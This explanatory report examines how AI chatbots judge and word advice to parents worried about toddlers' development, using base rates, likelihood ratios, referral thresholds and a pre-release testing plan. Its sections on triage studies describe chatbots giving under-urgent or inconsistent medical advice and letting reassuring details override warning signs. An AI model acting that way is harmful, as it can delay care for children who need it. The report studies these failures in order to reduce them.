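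OpenAI said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. The researchers had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, whereas in ordinary use it can hedge. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested this objection by giving the same 60 cases to six leading models in different formats. Format mattered, but the models did slightly worse when the cases were rewritten in a patient's own words and they could answer freely. They did best when they read a patient's words but had to choose a category. OpenAI may be right that the test was artificial, but a more natural one wouldn't necessarily produce better results.

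Newer models may make fewer of these errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5's advice about breathing problems wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of responses and was too urgent in 5.3%. The cases were different, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models improved.

### Reassuring details

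Parents who describe a worry usually add other details, such as that the child is affectionate, that his father also talked late, or that his grandmother thinks he is fine. These details can be relevant, but a chatbot may give them too much weight.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how AI advice changed when they added remarks in which family or friends played down the symptoms. The remarks had a clear effect only in cases where doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable. In those cases, the share of responses that departed from the usual advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which makes the effect sound larger than a rise of ten percentage points does. The advice became less urgent in only 21 of the 40 changes, and nearly all of it stayed within the range that doctors found acceptable.

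Many developmental concerns are borderline in the same way, so a similar remark could change a chatbot's advice about a toddler. Pressure from the parent may also affect the advice, as Zolfaghari (2025) found in *PediatricAnxietyBench* with two older models.

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues give more detail on how reassuring information might lead to missed cases. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), they gave five language models interviews in which 555 adults discussed stressful experiences. The models had to decide whether each person had an anxiety disorder, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any mental disorder. Clinicians had used structured interviews to diagnose the same people.

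The researchers then examined the explanations from one model, GPT-4.1 Mini. When it missed anxiety or PTSD, its explanations often mentioned the symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, had support or was functioning well. Descriptions of trouble in daily life made a positive answer more likely, and reassuring details made it less likely.

ChatGPT Health's mistakes about asthma followed the same pattern. It identified a warning sign in the patient's blood gases, then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and recommended waiting. A chatbot could similarly flag that a toddler doesn't point or respond to his name, then reassure the parent because he is cuddly and good at puzzles, though neither trait rules out autism.

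This evidence is indirect, because all of Zhu and colleagues' participants were adults and, as they warn, a model's written explanation may not reveal how it reached its answer. Reassuring details are also sometimes good evidence. There is less reason for concern about a late talker who points, follows instructions and plays pretend games than about one who does none of these things. But it would be a mistake to let just any pleasant fact about the child cancel out a relevant sign.

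The study also shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. GPT-4.1 Mini's best result was on depression, which it judged correctly in 86% of cases. But only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time.

### Whether chatbots use base rates

A chatbot makes a base-rate error if it suggests autism because a description resembles autism, without considering how few children are autistic. If 3.2% of toddlers are autistic and a behavior is four times as common in autistic toddlers as in others, a toddler who shows it has about a 12% chance of being autistic. A chatbot could truthfully call the behavior "a common sign of autism," but a parent may take that to mean autism is likely.

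*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet handle such probabilities. The models read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Both models came close to the mathematically correct answer, as people did in an earlier study.

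This is weaker evidence of good base-rate reasoning than it seems. In nearly every trial, the models gave zero as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If that were true, the person who operated would have to be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Signs of developmental delay are almost never so decisive. Most also appear in typically developing children, so the probability of a delay depends heavily on the base rate.

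The order of the questions also affected the models. Claude always gave a final answer of 100% when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but typically answered 95% when it first estimated who was more likely to be the doctor. A parent who asks "could this be autism?" doesn't prompt a chatbot to consider the base rate first, so its answer may differ from the one it would give if it had.

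Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge a person who had used base rates about men and women as the models had. Both models criticized that person more than human participants did. For developmental questions, avoiding such information could reduce accuracy, because the same M-CHAT result can mean a higher chance of autism for a boy than for a girl. A chatbot that ignored the child's sex for the sake of fairness would overstate the risk for girls, understate it for boys, or both. But if clinicians miss some autistic girls, a chatbot that copied the recorded base rates could leave those girls unnoticed for longer.

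## How a model should tell a parent about an uncertain concern

A chatbot can't examine the child, rarely has test results, and may hear from the parent only once. It still has to reply to the parent whose 20-month-old says only a handful of words. Its developer can have it refer the parent to a doctor without giving a judgment, take the parent through a validated questionnaire, or give its own judgment.

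### Three policies

Declining to diagnose is the easiest policy to defend. *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model* (Jackson Brown, Stewart Muscat and colleagues, 2026) tested Hazel, a chatbot for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children, on 400 questions that parents had posted online. Any reply that attempted diagnosis or treatment automatically failed and scored zero. Hazel averaged 4.78 out of 5 for safety, though the researchers did the rating themselves and looked only at single replies. A chatbot that follows this rule won't frighten a family with a wrong diagnosis, and it leaves the judgment to someone who can see the child.

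A chatbot that sends every parent to a doctor in the same words tells them nothing about their child. It in effect flags every child, so the share of flagged children who have a delay equals the base rate. The parent of a girl who has stopped talking gets the same advice as the parent of a girl who is just quiet. Families may also wait a long time for help. Jackson Brown and colleagues report that almost one in six children in the UK have waited more than four years for an autism assessment. In the US, *Prevalence and Variation of Developmental Screening and Surveillance in Early Childhood* found that 52% of children aged 9 to 35 months in 2016 had gone a year without a health professional giving their parents a questionnaire or asking about concerns.

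Those children are the best reason for the questionnaire policy. A chatbot could ask their parents, at home, questions whose error rates researchers have measured, including some about behavior a parent might not think to mention, such as pointing. But those rates apply only to the original wording and procedure, so a chatbot that paraphrases one question and skips another is using an untested questionnaire. Even the original can miss many children, as the Toronto checklist did. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, warns that a child can score positive for reasons other than autism and that a negative score doesn't rule autism out.

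A chatbot that forms its own judgment can use everything the parent says, including that the family speaks two languages, that an older brother is autistic, and that the child used to say "ball" and no longer does. It can also answer the question the parent asked. But nobody knows how often these judgments are wrong, and they may change with the parent's phrasing.

If a parent asks whether their child has autism, the chatbot should decline to diagnose and explain why. But it should give a judgment when the parent asks what to do this week, because the parent has to choose something, even if it is to wait. A validated questionnaire, with its wording unchanged, can supply some of the evidence for that judgment.

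### Signs to ask about first

Some signs call for a prompt assessment even if the possible condition is rare. NICE tells professionals to refer any child under three who has lost language or social skills to an autism team. Children who lose motor skills at any age, or language after age three, should first see a pediatrician or a pediatric neurologist. Lost skills can be a sign of autism, but NICE also lists rarer explanations, including Rett syndrome and a severe form of epilepsy. Missing one of these could do far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

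Suspected hearing problems also need quick action. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *AAP Updates Hearing Assessment Recommendations* (2023) calls for a prompt hearing test whenever signs of a change in hearing appear, even if the child passed the newborn screen. Between 1 and 3 in every 1,000 children are born with atypical hearing, and a similar number become deaf or hard of hearing later in childhood. According to *Speech and Language Delay in Children*, routine US screening takes place at birth and not again until age four, so someone has to request a test for a 20-month-old.

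Parents may not volunteer these facts. The CDC (2025) milestone checklists include a question at every age about whether the child has lost any skills, and a chatbot should ask it too before it calculates anything.

### The child's age and the right base rate

If a child was born early, the chatbot should first correct the child's age. In *Corrected Age For Preemies* (2018), the American Academy of Pediatrics tells parents to subtract the number of weeks before 40 that the child was born, and to use the corrected age for the first two years. A 20-month-old born at 32 weeks has a corrected age of about 18 months. The CDC expects most 18-month-olds to try to say three or more words besides "mama" and "dada", so a handful of words may be enough to meet the milestone.

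However, NICE lists birth before 35 weeks among the factors that make autism more common. A chatbot that corrects the child's age for prematurity, finds the child on target and stops there has overlooked this higher base rate.

A missed milestone is fairly weak evidence by itself. According to the CDC's *Milestones by 18 Months*, the CDC chooses milestones that at least 75% of children reach by the stated age, so up to a quarter may miss any given milestone. Suppose a quarter miss one, and 10% of all children have a delay. Even if every child with a delay missed the milestone, only 10 of every 25 children who missed it would have a delay.

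Choosing the base rate is harder. About 3% of US children are autistic, but parents who ask a chatbot are not a random sample. *Risk Assessment for Parents Who Suspect Their Child Has Autism Spectrum Disorder* studied 115 children whose parents were already concerned, and 74% of them screened as at risk on the M-CHAT with its follow-up interview. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and the families had volunteered for the study. In the Canvas Dx trial, which also enrolled children with an existing concern, specialists diagnosed autism in 29%. The share is often around half in specialty clinics, according to *Evidence‐based use of scalable biomarkers to increase diagnostic efficiency*.

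The right starting rate for the parent of the 20-month-old is probably somewhere between 3% and 29%, but nobody has measured it. A sound answer should make sense at both ends of that range. If the chatbot starts from a higher rate because the parent is worried, it must not count the worry again as evidence.

### Updating the base rate

A flag or a pass multiplies the odds that a child has a condition by a number called its likelihood ratio, which is below 1 for a pass. In Philadelphia, 61.2% of autistic toddlers passed the M-CHAT/F, compared with 94.9% of other toddlers, so a flag multiplied the odds of autism by 7.6 and a pass multiplied them by 0.64.

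The table compares a child with no known risk factor and a child with an autistic older sibling. NICE lists having an autistic sibling as a factor that raises the chance of autism, and a commonly quoted estimate of the chance for these children is about 20%.

| | No known risk factor | Autistic sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 20% |
| Odds before the screen | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Odds after a flag (× 7.6) | 0.24 | 1.9 |
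| Probability after a flag | 19% | 66% |
| Probability after a pass | 2% | 14% |

The same questionnaire answers mean that a child with an autistic sibling is probably autistic and that a child without one probably isn't. A child who passes but has an autistic sibling is almost as likely to be autistic as a child who fails but has no autistic sibling.

The ratio is uncertain. With the pooled figure of 35.6 from dos Santos and colleagues, a flag would raise a 3% chance to 52%. The Philadelphia ratio is safer for ordinary use because it comes from everyday clinics. No one has measured a ratio for a parent's three typed sentences, so a chatbot reply of "there is a 19% chance" would be falsely precise. A rough calculation can still keep the chatbot from treating a common behavior as strong evidence.

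Combining several signs can also mislead. Suppose two behaviors are each four times as common in autistic toddlers as in others. If they are independent within each group, the ratios multiply to 16 for a child who shows both, and a 3% probability of autism rises to 33%. If they nearly always occur together, the second behavior adds almost no information, and the probability stays close to the 11% that one behavior alone would give. Few words, little pointing and trouble following directions often occur together, so multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the risk.

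### When the probability is high enough to act

A parent's decision about what to do should depend on both the probability of a delay and what is at stake. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer developed a threshold model of medical decisions that accounts for both. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* applies the model to deciding whether to refer a patient.

Let *p* be the probability that the child has a problem the referral would address. Let *B* be the benefit of a needed referral and *H* the harm of an unneeded one, both compared with not referring. On average, a referral then gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when

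*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

*A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* (Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues, 2016) assumes that pediatricians regret missing a child with a disorder three times as much as referring one who doesn't benefit. If that ratio is right, *B* is three times *H* and the threshold is 25%. The flagged toddler with no risk factor, at 19%, would fall below it, and the one with an autistic sibling, at 66%, would be well above it.

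That applies to a referral for autism alone. In Philadelphia, 72% of flagged toddlers had some developmental problem, so a referral for a general developmental evaluation would easily meet the same threshold. The chatbot has to identify what the referral is for before it can assess whether the probability is high enough.

Each piece of advice also has its own threshold. The values below are invented, with *H* set to 1 in each row.

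| Advice | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask for a hearing test" | 50 | 2% |
| "Ask for a developmental evaluation" | 10 | 9% |
| "This may be autism" | 2 | 33% |

A 3% chance of a hearing problem would justify a hearing test, because an unneeded test takes the family a morning, while an unnoticed problem can hold back a child's language for years. The same chance of autism would be far too low to justify telling the parent "this may be autism," which can frighten them and lead people to label the child. Mentioning autism also adds little benefit if the chatbot has already recommended an evaluation that would detect it.

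*H* also varies with the situation. It is higher where clinics are full, because an unneeded referral makes another child wait longer. It is also higher when the parent hadn't suspected anything, because raising the possibility may then cause distress, as NICE warns. A chatbot therefore needs stronger evidence to bring up autism when a parent has asked about sleep than when the parent has asked about autism.

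The same reasoning applies to a questionnaire's cutoff. In an invented example in Scientific American, lowering the cutoff from 6 to 4 cuts the share of affected children the questionnaire misses from 26% to 4%, but raises the share of unaffected children it flags from 28% to 50%. The lower cutoff would make much more sense if a flag led to a hearing test than if it led to a specialist assessment.

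Doctors seldom state their thresholds for referral, which seem to vary widely. Across ten screening trials that Sheldrick and colleagues compiled, doctors referred from 10% to 86% of the children who screened positive. In the researchers' model, doctors adjust their thresholds as they learn of past mistakes. A chatbot usually gets no information about what happened to the child, so its developer has to choose a threshold deliberately and write it down.

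### Separating the probabilities from the language

A language model can describe this reasoning fluently and still get the numbers wrong. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the calculations to a separate program. In its system, MoBayes, the language model only converts what the patient says into structured answers and writes the next question. The separate program has a table of how common each disease is and how often each disease produces each symptom. After every answer, it updates the probabilities and picks the question expected to be most informative. When one disease passes a set threshold, the program names it. If none has passed when the questions run out, the program abstains, much as Canvas Dx does.

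MoBayes also handles vague answers in a way that would suit parents. If someone says "I think she points sometimes", the language model assigns the answer one of five confidence labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program gives less certain answers less weight.

Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes with language models that ran the whole consultation themselves. On 50 simulated patients, MoBayes with a small, cheap model put the right disease first in 78% of cases, against 60% for the best large models alone. MoBayes had an advantage because its table came from the same artificial dataset as the test patients. When a language model supplied the table instead, MoBayes with a cheap model only matched the large model's accuracy on the cases it answered, though at about a tenth of the price per token. On another benchmark, with 100 cases, a rival system beat MoBayes 80% to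 70%.

MoBayes can't handle developmental questions as it stands. It covers only the diseases in its table, and nobody has a table of how often parents of autistic, deaf or typically developing toddlers describe each behavior. It also treats symptoms as independent once the disease is known, which would exaggerate the risk for a toddler with several related signs. Most worrying here, it can't use information the patient volunteers outside the current question. If a parent who is asked about pointing replies "no, and she's stopped saying mama", MoBayes couldn't use the second half of the answer, which is the most important fact in the conversation.

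Developers could still borrow part of the design. Fixed code could calculate the child's corrected age, store base rates and thresholds, and check every message for mentions of lost skills, while the language model handles the conversation. An outside reviewer could then inspect the base rates and thresholds, which is much harder when they are implicit in a language model.

### Putting it into words

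Probabilities are easier to understand as counts of children. "About 1 in 5 toddlers with these answers turn out to be autistic, and 4 in 5 do not" is clearer than "a 19% risk", partly because it mentions the children who are not autistic. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that even counts can require mental arithmetic, so the chatbot should do the arithmetic and give the parent only the final count. The paper also cites evidence that icon arrays, in which colored figures stand for the people affected, improve judgments of medical risk.

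The reply should describe the skill, not the child's character. A parent can check "She uses about five words", and it will still be an accurate record in a year, whereas "She is delayed" may not be. The American Academy of Pediatrics similarly removed "failed", "loss" and "impairment" from its hearing report.

"Every child develops at their own pace" is empty reassurance because it is equally true of children with and without a delay. Specific reassurance is better, but it has to rest on relevant facts. For example, NICE tells professionals not to rule out autism just because a child makes good eye contact, smiles and shows affection to family members. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Language Delay* tells parents it's fine to get a second opinion if they are still concerned after a doctor says the child will catch up.

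A kind tone doesn't make up for missing information. In *Communication of Screen-Positive Newborn Bloodspot Screening Results for Metabolic Conditions in Ireland*, parents who had received a positive result by phone valued kindness and clear information from the caller. Their complaints included too little information and speaking to someone who couldn't answer their questions.

A reply should also give the parent a next step they can take this week, including whom to contact and what to ask for. In *Challenges to implementation of developmental screening in urban primary care*, doctors referred 251 young children to early intervention, and only 128 completed the referral. A suggestion to "consider seeking an evaluation" would probably lead a smaller share of parents to follow through.

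Official advice differs on whether waiting is acceptable. The CDC tells parents "Don't wait", while NICE lets professionals consider a period of watchful waiting if the concerns don't justify a referral. A recheck date makes either approach safer. The parent can book the hearing test now and look at the child's words again in two months, so that the concern isn't forgotten.

### What people absorb from an AI, and what the AI stores

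Telling people once that a condition is rare may not be enough. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 adults in the UK to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants judged each patient, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with an AI trained on balanced data and 60 with one trained on far too many dengue cases.

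Advice from the dengue-heavy AI roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced AI. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy AI also chose dengue more often before they saw the advice, while those using the balanced AI chose it less often.

They didn't even trust the dengue-heavy AI much. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. So a parent who is skeptical of a chatbot may still come to see autism in ordinary behavior. The study was small, both AIs were wrong about half of the patients shown, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. Still, the study suggests that a chatbot should repeat how common a condition is whenever it mentions it.

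Stored information could cause a similar drift inside the chatbot. Suppose a parent asks about a child's words in March, and the system saves the note "child may be autistic". When the parent asks about tantrums in June, the chatbot may interpret them as another sign because of the note, and its answer then sounds to the parent like a second, independent opinion. If the system treats the March flag as new evidence each time, applying a ratio of 7.6 twice raises the probability from 3% to 64%, although nobody has learned anything new about the child. No published test seems to have measured how often this happens.

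The safest note records an observation with its date and source, such as "at 20 months, parent reported about five words; hearing not yet tested". The system can update this note in a later conversation, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a diagnosis. The system should also save the result if an assessment finds no delay, let the parent read and delete the notes, and drop old observations once the child has outgrown them.

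### Two replies to the same parent

The parent asks whether it is normal for their 20-month-old daughter to say five or six words. A weak reply might read as follows.

| Weak reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Don't worry, every child develops at their own pace!" | This is true of every child, so it says nothing about this one. It also comes before any question about lost skills or hearing, and the reply never asks one. |
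| "That said, speech delay is a common early sign of autism." | Many autistic children do talk late, but the parent needs to know how many late talkers are autistic. The sentence also turns "five or six words" into a delay. |
| "If she is affectionate and makes eye contact, it's probably nothing." | NICE warns professionals against ruling out autism on these grounds. A hearing problem wouldn't make her less affectionate either. |
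| "If you're still concerned, consider talking to a pediatrician." | It names no test and no date, and it makes the appointment depend on how anxious the parent feels. |

A better reply needs to say how many late talkers catch up, but estimates differ. The Hanen Centre's *How to Tell if Your Child is a Late Talker* says that 20% to 30% of late talkers who are otherwise progressing well go on to have significant difficulties with language. Van Agt and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 60% of early language delays resolve, which implies that at least 40% do not. The reply can give a range that covers both estimates.

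| Better reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "First, has she stopped using any words or skills she once had, or do you have any doubts about her hearing? If so, call her doctor now." | These signs need prompt attention at any base rate, so they come before everything else. |
| "Five or six words is on the low side for 20 months. Most children try at least three by 18 months, besides 'mama' and 'dada'. If she was born early, count her age from her due date." | It answers the question, describes the skill and gives the parent a standard to check. It also corrects for prematurity without assuming it. |
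| "Many children like her catch up, but roughly 2 to 4 in every 10 late talkers go on having difficulty with language. I can't tell from a message which group she is in." | The count includes both outcomes, and the chatbot admits what it can't know. |
| "Does she point to show you things? Does she follow a simple request, like 'give me the ball', when you don't gesture?" | Both are on the CDC's 18-month checklist. The answers say more than another detail about her vocabulary would. |
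| "Whatever the answers, ask her doctor this week for a hearing test, even if she passed one at birth, and for developmental screening. In the US you can also call your state's early intervention program yourself." | These steps have low thresholds. The parent knows whom to call and what to request, and doesn't need a diagnosis first. |
| "Write down her words today and again in two months. If the list has hardly grown, or you are still worried, go back, even if someone has told you she'll catch up." | It sets a recheck date and tells the parent what would count as a reason to return. |

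The better reply doesn't mention autism, partly because having few words at 20 months is weak evidence of it. The appendix to the NICE guideline, which ILAE's *Supplement 7 Features of Autism* reproduces, gives fewer than ten words *by age two* as an example of a possible sign, and this child is four months younger than that. Some clinicians would object to the omission, since NICE tells professionals to discuss the possible causes, which may include autism, while stressing that there may be many explanations. But a professional can watch the parent's face and answer the next question.

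The chatbot can leave autism out of its first reply, but it shouldn't hide the possibility. If the parent asks, it should say that about 3 in 100 children are autistic, that having few words isn't enough to show whether their daughter is one of them, and that her upcoming screening can include autism. If the parent answers that she doesn't point or follow requests, the chatbot should say that these signs make a full evaluation more important and recommend an autism screen by name. If the parent adds that her older brother is autistic, the base rate rises to about 20%. A sign only twice as common in autistic toddlers as in others would then raise the probability to 33%, which is the threshold for saying "this may be autism" in the invented example.

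## How to test this behavior before release

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer should know how often it wrongly flags a child, how often it misses one who needs help, and what parents do after reading its replies. Existing benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, provide little of this information. Most test whether a model knows medicine or refers sick people to a doctor. They rarely penalize it for alarming the parents of a healthy child.

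### What existing benchmarks measure

PediatricAnxietyBench comes closest to a worried parent's situation. Zolfaghari assembled 300 questions about children's health. Half are real questions that patients sent to doctors online, and a language model wrote the other half, adding pressure such as "it's 3AM" or "don't give me generic answers". Fever is the largest named topic, with 50 questions. Thirteen questions concern behavior, but development is not a named topic.

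A program scored each reply by searching for key phrases. It awarded up to 6 points for hedging, 3 for a referral and 3 for recognizing an emergency, and subtracted 3 for a definite diagnosis. The scale supposedly runs to 15, but these points add up to only 12. Two Llama models averaged 5.5. Zolfaghari reports that replies with more hedging were much safer, but hedging was part of the safety score, so some correlation was inevitable.

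*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reused an earlier study's questions with a different scale, and the main results reversed. The larger Llama model scored higher than the smaller one in the earlier study (6.26 against 4.95) but lower in this one (9.70 against 10.36). Pressure from the parent lowered scores in the earlier study but raised them here. Zolfaghari attributes the change to better safety training in newer models, but both studies used the same two Llama models. The new ranking also depends on counting 24 requests that failed for technical reasons as zeros. Without them, the larger model averages about 10.5 and is ahead again.

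On the new scale, a reply that says only "please see a doctor" scores at least 10 of the 15 points, which was the median score of all three models in the study. The benchmark therefore rewards a chatbot for sending every parent to a doctor.

OpenAI's HealthBench is much larger and more carefully built. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks whether each reply meets them. Criteria like these could penalize needless alarm. But points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another, so a thorough reply might score well even if it brought up autism without good reason. Averages also hide occasional bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench performance drops by a third in the worst case.

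*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to those written by other physicians and found fewer missed warning signs in the model's replies. OpenAI does not report a false alarm rate.

A pediatric benchmark has a similar gap. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions and more than 200 real cases, organized by a list of 211 diseases. A model that found something wrong with every child could do well on such cases.

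A developer therefore needs a separate test for developmental flags. The plan below starts with the cheapest steps.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Define a flag | Hints of a problem that a keyword search would miss |
| 2. Build the cases | False flags for typically developing children |
| 3. Change one fact at a time | Replies that ignore a relevant fact or react to an irrelevant one |
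| 4. Score each error separately | Misses, diagnoses and erratic replies hidden by a good average |
| 5. Calculate net benefit | Flags that do more harm than good |
| 6. Test with parents | Missing information from parents, and replies they misunderstand |
| 7. Release in stages | Harm that appears only in real use |

### 1. Define what counts as a flag

A reply can flag a child without using words such as "delay" or "autism". For example, "It's great that you're catching this early" implies that there is something to catch. People should therefore read the replies, or at least check a sample of those sorted by a program. For each reply, they can record separately whether it implies a problem, whether it names a condition, and what it advises the parent to do and how soon.

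Some flags are conditional, such as "if she doesn't point, ask for an autism screen". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reran the ChatGPT Health cases on other models and found that 60% of free-text replies in the emergency cases made the urgency conditional on something the patient was asked to check or report. A tester should count conditional flags separately, then supply the missing fact and score the next reply.

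Raters also need to judge what a reply recommends separately from whether they agree with it. In the same study, two language models sorted the free-text replies by urgency and classified 11.5% of them differently. A physician reviewed 15 of these disputed replies. The physician's reading of what each reply recommended matched at least one model's classification, but the physician's own preferred advice matched the study's answer key in only 6 of the 15 cases.

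The test should use the format that parents will see. For one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text replies but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter from A to D. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free-text replies and in none of the multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice test of developmental advice could be just as misleading.

### 2. Build cases mostly from typically developing children

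If 3% of toddlers are autistic, a tester would need about 3,300 randomly chosen toddlers to find 100 who are autistic. A more practical approach is to include extra autistic children and adjust the results for their overrepresentation. Most of the other cases should be typically developing children. Many of these should be near the cutoff for a milestone, such as an 18-month-old with three words or a toddler who points only now and then, because false flags are most likely for them.

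In the invented test below, a chatbot answers questions about 1,000 toddlers.

| Group | Cases in the test | Flagged | Share of ordinary toddlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 200 | 160 (80%) | 3% |
| Not autistic, near a milestone limit | 400 | 64 (16%) | 20% |
| Not autistic, well past the milestones | 400 | 16 (4%) | 77% |

In the test, 160 of the 240 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 67%. To find the PPV for toddlers in the general population, the tester applies the flag rates for autistic and non-autistic toddlers to each group's real share of that population. Among 1,000 toddlers, the chatbot would flag 24 who are autistic and about 63 who are not, so only 28% of its flags would be correct.

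Nobody knows how common autism is among the children of parents who ask chatbots, so the tester should report the positive predictive value (PPV) for several possible rates. If 29% of the children were autistic, as in the Canvas Dx trial, this chatbot's PPV would be 83%.

A small test can make a chatbot look safer than it is. If the chatbot flags none of 60 typically developing children, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 5%, because a chatbot with a 5% rate would pass a 60-case test without an error about once in 20 tries. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 such cases with no false flags.

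The best test cases come from studies that recorded parents' descriptions and then followed the children for years, because testers can check the chatbot's flags against what happened later. Clinicians can write more cases, but testers can use those only to check whether the chatbot agrees with clinicians. An independent group should also keep some cases secret, because a developer could train a model on public benchmarks such as HealthBench and PediatricAnxietyBench, even by accident.

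### 3. Change one fact at a time

A chatbot can reply reasonably to separate cases and still respond to the wrong details. To check for this, a tester writes several versions of the same message that differ in one fact. The examples below start from the parent whose 20-month-old daughter says about five words.

| Change to the message | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The child is 15 or 26 months old instead | Concern falls at 15 months and rises at 26 |
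| She was born eight weeks early | Concern about her words falls slightly, but the chatbot still asks about other signs |
| The developer's instructions give a base rate of 30% instead of 3% | The stated chance of autism rises, and the hearing advice stays the same |
| The parent adds "I'm panicking and can't sleep" | The tone becomes gentler, but the judgment stays the same |
| "Daughter" becomes "son" | Any stated chance of autism may rise somewhat, but the advice on hearing and lost skills stays the same |
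| The parent writes in Spanish | The judgment and advice stay the same |

Anxiety is the hardest of these to test because a parent's concern is some evidence of a problem, so a chatbot may reasonably respond differently to a worried parent than to a curious one. The two messages in this test express the same concern, but one parent is more upset. If the chatbot estimates a higher chance of autism for that parent's child, it is counting the parent's distress as evidence of autism.

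Someone must also check that each new version of a case changes only what it should. In the *Evaluation format* study, a physician reviewed 60 medical cases that a language model had rewritten in a patient's voice. Eight had changed in content or urgency. For example, one rewrite moved the story to a relative, and another added the remark "I don't have labs".

A chatbot can judge the same message differently from one run to the next, so a tester should run each message several times and use the most common judgment. Suppose 200 pairs of messages differ only in how anxious the parent sounds. In 20 pairs only the anxious version gets a flag, and in 5 pairs only the calm version does. If anxiety had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000, so the chatbot is almost certainly reacting to the parent's tone.

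Some test messages should change two facts at once. A chatbot may handle prematurity and a family history of autism correctly when each appears alone, but fail to account for the family history once it has corrected the child's age for prematurity.

### 4. Score each kind of error separately

A single safety score can hide the errors that matter most. Missing a child who has stopped talking is much worse than recommending an unnecessary hearing test. A developer might reasonably refuse to release a chatbot that misses any case of lost skills during testing, but accept some false flags that lead only to a routine checkup.

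The tester should count false flags separately for children near a milestone limit and children well past it, since an error in the second group suggests a more basic problem. The tester should also count every reply that names a condition the parent didn't mention. Such a reply can be wrong under the thresholds in the previous section even when the same signs justify an evaluation.

Calibration is harder to score because chatbots usually answer in words rather than percentages. Testers can group the replies by their wording. If the chatbot describes 100 children as "probably fine" and 15 of them turn out to have a lasting language problem, the phrase corresponds to an 85% chance that the child is fine. Testers can then check whether parents understand it that way. The corrections for the mix of cases in step 2 also apply here.

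Testing for consistency requires running each message several times. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a message one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it, and ten runs have about a 65% chance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who sent a chatbot very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

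Physicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is good. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians were split on 22.5% of their HealthBench judgments. The share was highest, at 30%, for whether a chatbot should have asked for more information. A parent's short message about a late talker often raises this question.

The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation left out context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Testers can therefore reduce disagreement by deciding in advance which questions the chatbot should ask in each case before it gives a judgment. They shouldn't simply fill in the missing facts, because real parents will leave some out.

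### 5. Calculate net benefit

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate often point in opposite directions when a tester compares two chatbots. Net benefit combines them in one number, using the referral threshold *t* from the previous section:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of right flags, FP is the number of wrong flags, and *n* is the number of children. The last factor is the weight of a wrong flag relative to a right one. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 1/9, so nine unneeded referrals cancel the benefit of one needed referral. At 20%, it is 1/4.

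In Philadelphia, the M-CHAT/F flagged about 8.5 autistic toddlers and 50 others per 1,000. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 8.5 − 50/9, or about +3 per 1,000. That equals the benefit of a screen that finds 3 autistic children per 1,000 and flags no one else. At a 20% threshold, it is 8.5 − 50/4, or about −4, so it would be better not to refer anyone based on this screen.

| Net benefit per 1,000 toddlers | *t* = 1% | *t* = 10% | *t* = 20% |
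|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer those the screen flags | +8 | +3 | −4 |
| Refer everybody | +12 | −87 | −223 |

The net benefit of acting on the flags reaches zero when the threshold equals the PPV, here 14.6%. Referring everybody is best only at a very low threshold. Such a threshold could make sense for a quick, harmless check, but not for a specialist assessment.

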